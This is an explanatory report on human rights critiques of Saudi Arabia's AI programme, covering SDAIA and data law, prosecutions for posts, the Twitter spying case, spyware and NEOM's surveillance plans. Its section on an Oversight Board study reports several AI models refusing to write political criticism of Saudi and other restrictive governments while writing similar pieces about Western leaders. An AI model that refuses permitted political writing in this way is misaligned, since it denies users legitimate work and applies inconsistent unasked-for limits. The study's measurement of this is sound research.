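# Human rights critiques of Saudi AI: surveillance, censorship and "AI-washing"

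## Saudi AI institutions, the laws on speech and data, and the three charges

Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy whose government has treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a national priority since 2019. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the prime minister, runs the government. Human rights organisations and some academic researchers bring three charges against its AI programme: that the state punishes and filters speech, that it uses data to monitor people or plans to do so, and that AI projects and conferences improve the image of a government that jails its critics. Critics call the practice described in the third charge "AI-washing". Saudi officials present the programme as economic development and point to a data protection law that regulators have enforced since 2024.

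### Who runs Saudi AI

The main public body is the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), which King Salman created by royal decree on 30 August 2019. According to Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025), an entry in the state's online encyclopedia, SDAIA has a direct link to the prime minister and sole responsibility for national data. Its National Data Management Office writes data policy and checks that other bodies comply, while its National Information Center stores government data. The Information Center dates from 1979 and used to belong to the Ministry of Interior. Saudipedia's *National Information Center* (2021) lists the platforms it operates, among them Absher (a portal for government services), Nafath (the national login) and the National Data Bank, which draws on more than 240 government systems. SDAIA therefore sets the rules for data and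 also holds a large share of the state's data.

The crown prince chairs SDAIA's board, according to a statement by the authority's president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, in Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA President*. Ajel News' *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management* (2019) named eight founding members. Four held security posts: the interior minister, the national security adviser, the chief of general intelligence and the head of state security. The other four held economic and communications portfolios. The security services therefore had a formal say in the authority from the start, though a board seat does not prove that an agency draws on SDAIA's data, and appointments may have changed since 2019.

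Much of the money comes from the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2025* describes the crown prince as the fund's chairman and sole decision-maker. In May 2025 PIF launched HUMAIN to build data centres and language models. PIF owns the company outright, so HUMAIN answers to the crown prince through the fund. Vanderbilt's *Saudi AI strategy* describes a two-track system in which SDAIA handles public policy and HUMAIN handles commercial work.

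PIF also finances NEOM, a development zone on the Red Sea coast that the government announced in 2017. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, puts its planned cost at $500 billion. NEOM's best-known project is The Line, a linear city that its planners intended to run on residents' data. Human Rights Watch reports that the authorities forcibly evicted members of the Huwaitat community from the NEOM site, arrested people who protested and killed one resident.

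The stated purpose of all this comes from Vision 2030, the plan that the crown prince launched in 2016 to reduce the country's dependence on oil. SDAIA's national strategy, published in October 2020, set targets for 2030:

- a place among the top fifteen countries in AI
- more than 20,000 data and AI specialists
- about 75 billion riyals (roughly $20 billion) of investment
- 300 start-ups.

The cabinet later named 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence. Al-Ghamdi welcomed the decision as a way to serve humanity, raise the quality of life and draw international attention to the kingdom. Some critics accept part of this case. SMEX argues that models trained in the region could handle Arabic dialects better than American platforms' moderation tools, which often misread them. Its objection is about who owns the systems and who can hold the owner to account.

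### The laws on online speech

Prosecutors rely on two statutes in cases about online speech, the Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 and a later counter-terrorism law. Mondaq's *The Digital Economy Policy and SDAIA's Role* lists unauthorised access, cyber fraud and defamation among the offences in the 2007 law. Because it includes defamation, the law applies to what people write as well as to crimes such as hacking. State Media Monitor's *Saudi Arabia* reports that the authorities have used both laws against journalists, and it finds no effective guarantee of press freedom in the kingdom's Basic Law.

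The counter-terrorism law carries heavier consequences. Human Rights Watch calls its provisions overbroad and vague, and says the law gives the authorities wide powers to arrest and detain people without judicial oversight. Cases go to the Specialized Criminal Court, which tries terrorism offences and has imposed prison terms of several decades for social media posts. Human Rights Watch disputes the courts' treatment of these posts as terrorism and regards them as peaceful expression.

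Vague wording also affects people who are never prosecuted, because anyone who cannot tell which remarks are offences has reason to avoid the whole subject. ALQST's *Press freedom needs strengthening more than ever in Saudi Arabia* reports that self-censorship has become widespread because people fear punishment for even mild or indirect criticism.

None of these prosecutions requires AI, since an informant, a police officer reading posts or an automated system could bring the same post to a prosecutor's attention. A conviction for a post is therefore strong evidence that the state punishes speech, but it reveals very little about which tools the state used to find the speaker.

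### The Personal Data Protection Law

Saudi Arabia adopted its first general data protection law in 2021 and amended it in 2023. Full enforcement began on 14 September 2024, according to the law firm CMS. The law applies to "controllers", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data, including ministries and other public bodies. The state therefore has the same duties as a company, but with considerable exceptions. The table lists the main ones, taken from MISA's *Personal Data Protection Law* (2025), the Ministry of Investment's published English text.

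| Articles | General rule | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | A controller needs the person's consent to process data. | A public body needs no consent if security or a judicial requirement calls for the processing. |
| 4 and 9 | People may see the data that a controller holds on them. | A public body may limit access for security purposes. |
| 10 | A controller collects data from the person directly and keeps to the original purpose. | A public body may collect data elsewhere, or reuse it, for security or the public interest. |
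| 13 | A controller tells people who is collecting their data. | This duty lapses when the collection is for security purposes. |
| 15 | A controller may not disclose data to others. | A public body may obtain data for security or the public interest. |

Article 1 defines nineteen terms, but not "security". The law gives special status to sensitive data, which includes political belief, religious belief and biometric data used for identification. A controller that relies on its own "legitimate interest" may not process sensitive data without consent, but the security exception in the same article has no such limit. Articles 9 and 16, read together, require a controller to refuse people access to their own data if disclosure would harm the Kingdom's reputation.

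SMEX reviewed the 2021 version of the law article by article and found much of it in line with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It called the exceptions for security and reputation vague, but noted that the GDPR lets states restrict access to data on comparable grounds. SMEX worried most about how the law would be enforced. An exemption does less damage where an independent regulator or court can review whether security really required the processing. The security exceptions remain after the 2023 amendments.

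The law lets the Council of Ministers choose the regulator, and the regulator is SDAIA. SMEX described a plan to hand supervision to the National Data Management Office after two years, but that office is part of SDAIA. Complaints also go to SDAIA, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2024 Comparisons* (2024). A resident who suspected misuse of records in the National Data Bank would therefore have to complain to the authority that runs it, whose board the crown prince chairs. This design creates a conflict of interest, though it is not evidence of any particular misuse.

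SDAIA's board has also approved rules on the "secondary use" of data. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that the rules let public and private bodies process data for purposes other than the original one, in the public interest and for research and innovation. The stated aim is to balance the benefits of sharing data with protecting it.

Officials reply that the state takes privacy seriously. In Saudi Gazette's *Public Prosecution* (2026), prosecutors warned that disclosing personal data without legal authority is a crime. In Arab News' *AI watchdog building a national framework to protect personal data* (2026), SDAIA said it was developing systems to keep people's data secure. Both statements address leaks and unauthorised disclosure, but neither addresses the critics' worry about access that the law authorises.

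A related complaint is that the kingdom has no binding rules specific to AI. ADHRB's *AI Regulation in Saudi Arabia* argued that the government had issued only guidelines, so it could breach international privacy standards without breaking its own laws. This goes too far as a description of the law as a whole, because the data law is binding and covers AI systems that process personal data. But for security uses, the exceptions in that law lead to much the same result.

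### The critics and what they can observe

Independent human rights groups cannot work openly inside Saudi Arabia, so the organisations that follow the country most closely are based abroad. ALQST, founded by Saudis in exile, works from London, and the European Saudi Organisation for Human Rights (ESOHR) from Berlin. Americans for Democracy & Human Rights in Bahrain (ADHRB) and Democracy for the Arab World Now (DAWN), which the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi founded, are in Washington. Larger international bodies also report on the kingdom: Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the digital rights group Access Now, and Freedom House, an American nonprofit that scores countries on political and internet freedom. Academic researchers contribute too, sometimes with campaigners, and ALQST issued its statement on press freedom jointly with the University of York's Centre for Applied Human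 Rights.

These groups work from a distance and depend on relatives, lawyers, former prisoners and leaked court papers. People who talk to them take risks. A 2026 report by the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, which CIVICUS Monitor's *Saudi Arabia Cracks Down on Online Critics* (2026) summarised, described pressure on the relatives and associates of critics abroad, drawing on more than twenty documented or credibly alleged cases linked to seven states, including Saudi Arabia. Former prisoners may not be free to speak either, as ALQST's *Still Not Free* reports that they remain under severe restrictions, including travel bans.

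The flow of information into Saudi Arabia is also limited. DAWN's *Meta, X, YouTube, Snap, TikTok* (2026), a joint statement with ALQST, ESOHR and two other groups, said the platforms had restricted more than 300 accounts inside Saudi Arabia at the government's request, which cut exiles off from audiences at home.

These conditions make the evidence uneven. Families and lawyers can pass on details of trials and sentences, but some cases never come to light, and published counts of prosecutions are probably too low. Researchers in London or Washington have much more difficulty finding out what happens inside a government database. SMEX acknowledges this in its study of AI investment in the Gulf, which uses only public sources, without interviews or internal documents. Most of these organisations are also advocates, and some have staff or founders whom the Saudi state has harmed, so it makes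 sense to look for the underlying judgment, contract or forensic report wherever one exists. This does not justify dismissing what they have collected, particularly as the state allows no independent monitor to check it.

### Censorship, surveillance and AI-washing as separate claims

Critics often present the three charges together. They are different claims, however, and they need different evidence.

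Censorship means the state punishes speech or filters it. Court judgments, charge sheets, removal requests to platforms and lists of blocked websites can all establish it. To establish that an AI product censors, someone also has to test the product, for example by asking a chatbot the same political question in Arabic and English, and then show that a refusal reflects a decision by its operator and not an accident of its training data.

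The surveillance charge is that the state uses data to monitor people, or will. Targeted surveillance collects information on chosen people, such as the owner of an anonymous account, while mass surveillance collects it on everyone in a place or on a service. Proof of targeted surveillance may come from a criminal trial or from traces of spyware on a phone. Proving mass surveillance usually requires contracts, technical documents or testimony from insiders. A broad legal exemption and a large database show only that a government could monitor its population. When critics predict that it will, as with The Line, they need evidence of the plan and some reason to think the government will carry it out.

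AI-washing is the hardest of the three charges to pin down. In business the word usually means overstating how much AI a product contains. Here it means using AI projects, summits or ethics pledges to improve the image of a government with a poor rights record, so the charge can be true even if the data centres are real and the models work. Part of the charge, the image-building, is easy to establish, because Al-Ghamdi openly named international attention as a benefit of the Year of Artificial Intelligence. But many governments with good rights records want that attention too. Critics therefore have to connect the image-building to the rights record by showing either that officials intended it to distract from abuses or that it had that effect on foreign governments, companies or the public, and each claim needs its own evidence.

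Any of these charges can be true while another is false. A long prison sentence for a post would be censorship even if every SDAIA database were used only for hospitals and traffic lights. A government could monitor a whole city without prosecuting any resident for speech. A summit might not improve the kingdom's reputation even if the charges of censorship and surveillance were proved.

The most widely used summary measure, Freedom House's yearly index of internet freedom, covers only part of this ground. In the 2025 edition, Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia* rated the country Not Free and gave it 25 points out of 100, where 100 is the freest. Freedom House has since published component marks that again add up to 25: 13 out of 25 for access, 7 out of 35 for limits on content and 5 out of 40 for users' rights. These marks appear to belong to the 2026 edition, which covers June 2025 to May 2026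 (Vesteinsson 2026, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*). The accompanying summary includes the execution of an online journalist in the period under review, which matches the execution of Turki al-Jasser in June 2025.

More than half of Saudi Arabia's points come from access. In the 2025 edition it received full marks for connection quality, but zero out of six on both state surveillance of internet activity and penalties for online activity. The index has no questions about AI systems or a government's reputation, so the score is relevant to censorship and surveillance in general, but not to AI-washing.

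## Censorship: the Twitter spying case, prosecutions for posts, and chatbots

Critics describe Saudi censorship as a chain in which officials find out who runs an anonymous account, prosecutors charge that person, other people stop posting, and AI systems eventually avoid the same subjects. American courts have closely examined one attempt to identify anonymous users, and Saudi courts have heard many cases against people for their posts. There is much less evidence connecting any of this to AI.

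### The Twitter spying case

Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, joined Twitter in 2013 as its media partnerships manager for the Middle East and North Africa. He helped well-known people in the region use the platform. Half of Twitter's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia. The fullest account of what he did is *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his convictions.

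In June 2014 Abouammo arranged a tour of Twitter's San Francisco offices for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs. During the visit he met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman who also ran the prince's charitable foundation, MiSK. Mohammed bin Salman then headed the private office of his father, the crown prince. Binasaker first asked for a blue verification badge for Mohammed bin Salman's account, and a MiSK employee later reported an impostor. Passing on such requests was part of Abouammo's job.

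The two men met again in London in December 2014, where Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch that Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed @mujtahidd, a widely followed anonymous account that posted allegations of corruption in the royal family. Binasaker later emailed Abouammo a dossier accusing the account of breaking Saudi law by slandering the royals.

Twitter's records show that Abouammo then used an internal tool called Profile Viewer to open the @mujtahidd account repeatedly until February 2015. The tool displayed a user's email address, phone number and IP addresses, which can help locate an internet connection. In February he also looked up @HSANATT, an account Twitter had suspended for impersonating a Saudi official. That month Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Abouammo left Twitter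 in May 2015, and Binasaker sent him another $100,000 in July and $100,000 more in January 2016.

By then Binasaker had a second contact at Twitter, Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer who helped keep the site running. Abouammo told the FBI that he had introduced Alzabarah to Saudi officials. Alzabarah met Binasaker in May 2015 and afterwards opened the @mujtahidd account many times. The criminal complaint, quoted in Brewminate (2026), alleges that Alzabarah accessed the data of more than 6,000 users between May and November, including at least 33 for whom Saudi police had filed emergency disclosure requests with Twitter.

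Twitter was warned about Alzabarah in late 2015 and questioned him. He fled to Saudi Arabia with his family, so he has not been tried on the allegations against him, and he took a job at MiSK. A former Twitter executive told BuzzFeed News, for its article *How Saudi Arabia Infiltrated Twitter*, that the company's general counsel had described the affair and ordered that no one discuss it.

FBI agents visited Abouammo at his Seattle home in October 2018. He admitted opening the @mujtahidd account but denied passing on any private information, and said that Binasaker had paid him for consulting. When the agents asked for proof, he went upstairs, made a false invoice and emailed it to them while they waited.

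In August 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted him on six counts:

- acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government
- conspiracy to commit fraud
- one count of wire and honest services fraud, which here meant betraying his employer's trust for payment
- two counts of international money laundering
- falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation.

The jury acquitted Abouammo of five other fraud counts. Investigators had not recovered his WhatsApp messages with Binasaker, and the trial judge found "no direct evidence" that he had handed over the data, though a good deal of circumstantial evidence. The look-ups, the payments and their timing make a handover likely, but it remains an inference. The US Supreme Court stated the handover as fact in *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), but it was deciding only where one count should have been tried and did not review that evidence.

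Abouammo received a 42-month sentence. The Ninth Circuit set it aside in December 2024 because the trial court had used an outdated method to calculate the victims' losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). The US Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, lists a resentencing hearing for 26 June 2025 but no result. He left prison that month.

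On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed only Ahmad Abouammo's falsification conviction. He had made the false invoice in Seattle, so prosecutors should have tried that count there. The other five convictions were not before the Court, which returned the case to the Ninth Circuit. No later ruling had been found by early December 2026.

The convictions are strong evidence that people around the crown prince wanted confidential data about an anonymous critic and paid an insider who had access to it. The insider used a company login and searched by username, so the convictions are not evidence about AI.

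A more recent case involves an AI company, but so far the evidence of state involvement is much weaker. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on suspicion of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He is charged with intercepting oral communications, and the complaint does not allege spying. But prosecutors cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI project in the kingdom, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also said that the Saudi government had booked his flights home.

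Judge Alex Tse first refused Alfozan bail, then granted it in November at $1 million. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

### The lawsuits against Twitter

Some imprisoned or exiled critics believe the Twitter insiders exposed them. Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker, used an anonymous account to mock the Saudi economy. Plain-clothes officers took him from the Red Crescent's offices in Riyadh in 2018, and in April 2021 the terrorism court sentenced him to 20 years. How the government linked him to the account "remains a mystery", according to Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023).

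At Abouammo's sentencing, the sister of a Saudi aid worker testified that the authorities had detained her brother over a satirical Twitter account and tortured him with beatings and electric shocks. The Ninth Circuit did not name the man, but the details match al-Sadhan's case.

In May 2023 al-Sadhan filed a racketeering suit against Twitter, the kingdom and several individuals. Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada and a friend of Jamal Khashoggi, had already sued the company. Both suits failed, and neither produced a finding that data from Twitter had led to an arrest.

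Cases like these are hard to win because the plaintiff has to connect a look-up in 2015 to a later injury. A jury could convict Abouammo without deciding what happened to the people whose accounts he opened, but a claim for damages depends on that. In 2018 researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, found signs of spyware on Abdulaziz's phone, which made his claim harder because Saudi agents could have got his messages and contacts that way instead. Delay is also a problem, and al-Sadhan sued about eight years after the look-ups.

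### Prison sentences for posts

The sentences for posts are well documented, however the authorities identify the people who write them. Police arrested Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, in January 2021 while she was on holiday in Saudi Arabia, over tweets supporting detained activists. The Specialized Criminal Court sentenced her to six years in prison. On appeal, judges raised the term to 34 years, and later hearings cut it to 27 and then to four, with a further four suspended. She left prison in February 2025.

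A Saudi court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death in July 2023 for posts on X and activity on YouTube. Human Rights Watch reported that his two X accounts had ten followers in total. An appeal court overturned the death sentence in August 2024, and judges sentenced him to 30 years in prison the following month.

In a Fox News interview in September 2023, the crown prince confirmed the death sentence, called it shameful and blamed laws that he said the government was trying to change. This unusual admission is hard to reconcile with the claim that such cases have nothing to do with speech.

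Manahel al-Otaibi, a fitness instructor, was sentenced to 11 years in prison in January 2024 after posting in support of women's rights and sharing photographs of herself without an abaya, the traditional loose robe. Saudi diplomats told the United Nations that she was convicted of terrorist offences unrelated to her posts. Human rights groups that examined the charges disagree, and the government could settle the dispute by publishing the judgment.

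The police had an ordinary reason to take an interest in al-Ghamdi, because he has a brother in Britain who is a prominent critic of the government. So their finding such a tiny account doesn't show that they used automated searching.

Deterrence is harder to document than punishment because nobody can count the posts that people decided not to write. The changes in al-Shehab's sentence suggest that uncertainty may be one deterrent, since someone considering a post cannot tell whether they risk four years in prison or 34.

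Fear of prosecution may also affect the text used to train language models. Osama Khalid, a volunteer administrator of the Arabic Wikipedia, was sentenced to five years in prison. An appeal court raised the term to 32 years in 2022, and later rulings shortened it. Developers commonly train language models on Wikipedia, so if editors inside the kingdom avoid political articles, the models will have less to learn from. Nobody has measured this effect.

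### Pegasus spyware

Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, lets an operator read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. This kind of targeted surveillance can expose a critic without help from an employee at a social media company.

Ghanem al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist in London, sued Saudi Arabia over the hacking of his phones and a physical assault. In 2022 the High Court rejected the kingdom's claim of state immunity. In January 2026 it awarded him more than £3 million, after finding a compelling case that Saudi Arabia or its agents were behind the hacking. The kingdom had stopped taking part in the case by then, so nobody challenged his evidence at that stage.

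Yahya Assiri, who founded ALQST, has brought a similar claim. In October 2024 the High Court allowed him to serve it on the Saudi government, a procedural step that did not find that the government hacked him. When journalists published allegations about Pegasus in 2021, a Saudi official denied through the state news agency that any body in the kingdom had used such software to monitor calls.

### HUMAIN Chat

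HUMAIN released its chatbot, HUMAIN Chat, in August 2025. It runs on ALLaM, an Arabic language model that SDAIA began and HUMAIN took over. At the launch, the company said the chatbot was designed primarily for Arabic speakers, understood Islamic and Middle Eastern culture well, and kept its data inside the kingdom in line with Saudi law. A promise of cultural fit could mean better handling of dialects and religious questions, but it could also include avoiding criticism of the monarchy. It is not clear from the launch statements which subjects the chatbot should refuse.

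Critics suspect that HUMAIN's chatbot filters political content, because the company answers to the crown prince and, being based in Riyadh, has good reason to fear the speech laws. These are reasons to test the chatbot, but they don't prove that it filters anything.

If HUMAIN Chat declined to criticise the crown prince, it might have been trained to avoid politics in general. A tester could check this by making the same request about Saudi and foreign leaders.

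### The Oversight Board's test of ten models

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, reports a test of this kind on ten models, none of them Saudi, from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board is the independent body that reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds it through a trust but had no role in the research.

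The researchers compared five countries that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In each place they picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and made seven requests about each. They requested two pieces of criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical poem), three yes-or-no opinions, and two pieces of material that depicted or justified violence.

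The researchers repeated every request five times in March 2026, in English and from an Australian internet address, and collected 13,524 responses. Software sorted the responses into refusals and answers. Its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

The main difference was in the flyers and poems. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive group and 34% about the restrictive group. They refused more requests about Saudi Arabia than about Chile, Japan, the United Kingdom or the United States. Refusal rates varied widely between models, and these are the rates for eight of the ten.

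| Model | Company | Permissive group | Restrictive group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. One of its replies stated that it could not make a flyer about any specific political leader, but it wrote all five requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused four of the five requests about the crown prince, and Llama 4 Maverick refused one. DeepSeek-V3 declined to criticise the Saudi government partly on the grounds that a flyer might break Saudi law, although the request came from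 Australia.

Results on the opinion questions were more mixed. Models refused to answer 41% of them for both groups. When they answered, they were less likely to say people should support the restrictive governments, and Llama 4 Maverick usually gave human rights as the reason. But they were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against those governments. Of 232 such answers, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% for the permissive group. Much of this looks more like caution about the user's safety than approval of the rulers.

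The Oversight Board could not establish the cause. Models may associate criticism of the Saudi monarchy with arrests because the two often appear together in their training text. If so, harsh sentences for critics could make foreign chatbots more cautious without any Saudi official contacting a developer. Companies may also train models to avoid legal trouble or harm to users, or deliberately restrict certain subjects. The Board notes that a model's own explanation does not reliably describe what produced its answer.

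The differences between models suggest that training text is not the whole explanation. Google's two models behaved very differently, which suggests that decisions made later in development matter a great deal. Speech laws cannot be the full explanation either, because Taiwan does not punish criticism of its leaders yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Some models may be reacting to political controversy in general.

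The study did not investigate whether any government had pressured a developer, and it offers no evidence that Saudi Arabia did. It tested the underlying models, not the finished chatbots, and the Board warns that later versions may behave differently. Every prompt was in English and came from Australia, so the results don't show what an Arabic speaker in Riyadh would get from the same models.

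## Surveillance: The Line's data plan and the state's existing systems

The Twitter look-ups and the Pegasus infections were targeted surveillance of particular critics. The Line raised the prospect of mass surveillance, because its planners wanted data on every resident.

### How The Line would have used data

Joseph Bradley, who ran NEOM's technology company (later named TONOMUS), described The Line's data plan in 2022 to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service, for its article *Saudi 'surveillance city'*. The city would collect data from residents' smartphones, their homes, facial recognition cameras and many other sensors. AI would use the data to manage power, water, waste, transport, healthcare and security for nine million people. In Bradley's example, the city could send a drone to check on a resident who shares location, health and movement data and has stayed still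 for too long.

He had gone further in a 2021 interview with Warner, published as *Neom’s head of tech on what daily life will be like*. Every resident would have a "digital twin", a computer model built from their daily habits, facial recognition data, blood type and genetic sequence. Planners would use the twins to prevent traffic jams and write personal health plans. A retina scan or facial recognition would check visitors in as they left the plane, so they could skip the passport desk. Bradley wanted to predict what people would do next, which he thought more valuable than knowing what they were already doing.

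These services have to identify each person. A traffic system can work from a count of vehicles, but a drone visit or a health plan requires a name and an address. TONOMUS presented this as an advantage in *Making smart cities personal*, a CNN International Commercial advertisement that it paid for in 2023. The advertisement contrasted The Line with ordinary smart cities, which pool anonymous data.

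Residents were to control all this through a "consent management platform". Rajesh Chitharanjan, a TONOMUS vice-president, described a single control panel in a companion advertisement, CNN International Commercial's *The essential building block of future cities*. It would show people which of their data the city used, who used it and why. Residents would choose what to keep private. They could then share the rest with particular companies or whole categories of provider, or let someone they trusted decide for them. Bradley told Context that people could opt out at any time and that the platform would pay them for sharing data, but he did not say how much. The platform would also alert them to a data breach, suspicious activity or any use of their data without consent.

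### The 90% figure

Accounts of The Line often say it would use 90% of the available data about its residents, a figure that comes from NEOM's own publicity. When the crown prince announced the project on 10 January 2021, NEOM (2021) estimated that the city would use 90% of "available data" to improve its infrastructure, compared with 1% in existing smart cities.

Later versions changed what the percentage measured. According to NEOM's *Fact Sheet*, the city would use and analyse 90% of the data it gathered. In December 2022 TONOMUS (2022) put the figure at 95% of "consented data", and in the 2023 advertisement Bradley made it more than 90% of "resident consented data". If a resident agreed to share nothing, the city would have no consented data to use, but 90% of available data would still be almost everything. NEOM did not explain in any of these statements how it arrived at the number.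 The figure is a slogan rather than a technical specification, but it is good evidence that NEOM wanted far more data than other cities use.

### The critics' argument and the replies

Vincent Mosco, who researched the social effects of technology, told Context that The Line was "in effect, a surveillance city". Marwa Fatafta of Access Now called the plan a privacy disaster waiting to happen. The critics' argument has three premises: residents could not consent freely, nobody independent could check how the city used their data, and the state has a record of monitoring its critics.

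Fatafta argued that payment distorts people's choice to consent and makes selling personal data seem normal. The pressure would be greater if people had to share data to live in the city. In *Neom* (2024), a briefing for investors, ALQST complained that it was unclear whether residents could opt out of data mining. Bradley said they could, at any time. Jonathan Reichental, who researches smart cities at the University of San Francisco, said that people already give their data away every day, so residents of The Line would at least earn something from it.

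Payment alone does not make consent worthless, and Reichental is right that the usual arrangement is no better for the user. Cameras are a harder problem for Bradley's answer, because a facial recognition camera has to capture a person's face before the system can tell whether that person has opted out. The platform could limit what happened to the image afterwards, but it could not let residents choose to walk down the street unrecorded.

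On oversight, Bradley pointed to the platform's alerts and said NEOM officials were addressing privacy concerns. Saudi Arabia also has the Personal Data Protection Law. But the alerts would come from TONOMUS, a NEOM subsidiary, and the crown prince chairs both NEOM and the board of the regulator, SDAIA. A Saudi marketing specialist in Dubai asked Context how he could trust that his data would go only to the services he had chosen. An outside auditor with access to the system could answer him, but neither Bradley nor Chitharanjan mentioned one in these accounts.

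The premise about the state's record has the most evidence, including the Twitter convictions and the High Court's findings on Pegasus. Reichental replied that The Line would be an "extreme continuation of what cities do today anyway". This is a fair point about collecting data, but Saudi residents who criticise a state project risk prosecution, and people elsewhere have more ways to object. Context noted that a resident of Hyderabad in India had sued his state over facial recognition, and that Alphabet's Sidewalk Labs had shelved a data-driven district in Toronto in 2020.

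Even a well-designed consent platform could not bind the security agencies. Under the data law's security exceptions, an agency could lawfully obtain data that a resident had marked as private, and the platform would have no duty to alert the resident.

Encrypting data with keys that only the resident held would be a stronger barrier, because the operator could not hand over anything readable. But a city cannot send a drone to a motionless resident unless its computers can read that person's location. TONOMUS advertised advanced encryption and intrusion detection, which would help keep hackers out but would not stop the operator from complying with an order to hand over data. As TONOMUS described it, the platform could do little more than control what a shop or a clinic saw.

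### What stands at NEOM today

Nobody lives in The Line. NEOM once expected it to have 1.5 million residents by 2030, but the forecast had fallen to 300,000 by the time the Wilson Center published *The Rise of Gulf Smart Cities*. In April 2026 the PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, said that having The Line by 2030 would be good but not essential, as Azhari and Ramadan reported for Reuters. He denied that NEOM had cancelled any projects. A month later, Martin (2026) reported in *Saudi’s NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030* that NEOM had postponed further work until after 2030 while the PIF moved money into ports and data centres.

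The retreat has continued since. Two sources said in October that officials had indefinitely shelved the World Cup stadium planned inside The Line, according to a Reuters report in Gulf Times, *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (2026). *The Line wird immer kleiner* (Hochwarth, 2026) notes that NEOM's website now describes phased building in line with demand. In November, *Saudiyaning 170 kilometrlik «oynavand shahri» endi talabga qarab quriladi* (Matnazarov, 2026) reported that the project was still in NEOM's official plans but had no new completion date.

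HUMAIN and DataVolt, a Saudi developer, have started building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt data centre campus at Oxagon, NEOM's industrial port, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gives a smaller planned total of 360 megawatts, to open in phases from the last quarter of 2027. Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts.

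Martin (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* that DataVolt intends to sell computing power abroad. A data center like this has no residents to monitor and no street cameras, so it could process surveillance data only if someone sent the data there.

The "surveillance city" criticism is therefore about a plan, though some critics write as if the city were already running. ADHRB's *The Digital Fortress* states in the present tense that NEOM collects extensive personal and behavioural data. At the moment this can apply only to people who work at the site or travel through it, and there is some evidence about both groups. According to Zawya, the Ministry of Interior has opened biometric gates at NEOM Bay Airport, a joint project of the passport directorate, SDAIA and NEOM. TKH Security's *Collaborating with Oxagon for Community Expansion Project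 in Neom, Saudi Arabia* describes the company installing face recognition, number-plate cameras and a central control centre at a site in Oxagon. This is a supplier's marketing, but the company has little reason to invent a system when its customer could deny that it exists.

*The Gulf's Smart City Future is Built on Total Surveillance*, an article by the campaign group European Centre for Democracy and Human Rights, describes a NEOM command centre that combines cameras, sensors and biometric gates to map people's behaviour and detect anomalies. The article attributes this to "a 2025 report" without naming the author or title, so readers cannot check the claim.

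Some kind of command centre does exist. The News International's *Neom Bay Airport levels up security with new technology* reported that the head of the passport directorate had toured "the project's command-and-control centre" along with the airport, but another News International article on the same visit described the centre as the airport's own. Neither article supports the claim about mapping behaviour, which should count as an allegation until someone produces the report.

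### The Huwaitat evictions

The best-documented harm at NEOM was done to the Huwaitat tribe, whose historic homeland is the site, before there was any city to monitor. About 20,000 members of the tribe face relocation, according to an estimate in Dezeen's *Neom being "built on the blood of Saudis" says ALQST's Lina Alhathloul*. Many resisted and published their objections on social media. ALQST reports that special forces raided the homes of people who refused to leave, and that many families never received the compensation officials had promised.

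In April 2020 special forces killed Abdul Rahim al-Huwaiti, who had posted videos to draw attention to the evictions. Saudi state security said at the time that he had opened fire on officers. A former intelligence officer, Colonel Rabih Alenezi, later told the BBC that the authorities had approved lethal force against people who resisted eviction.

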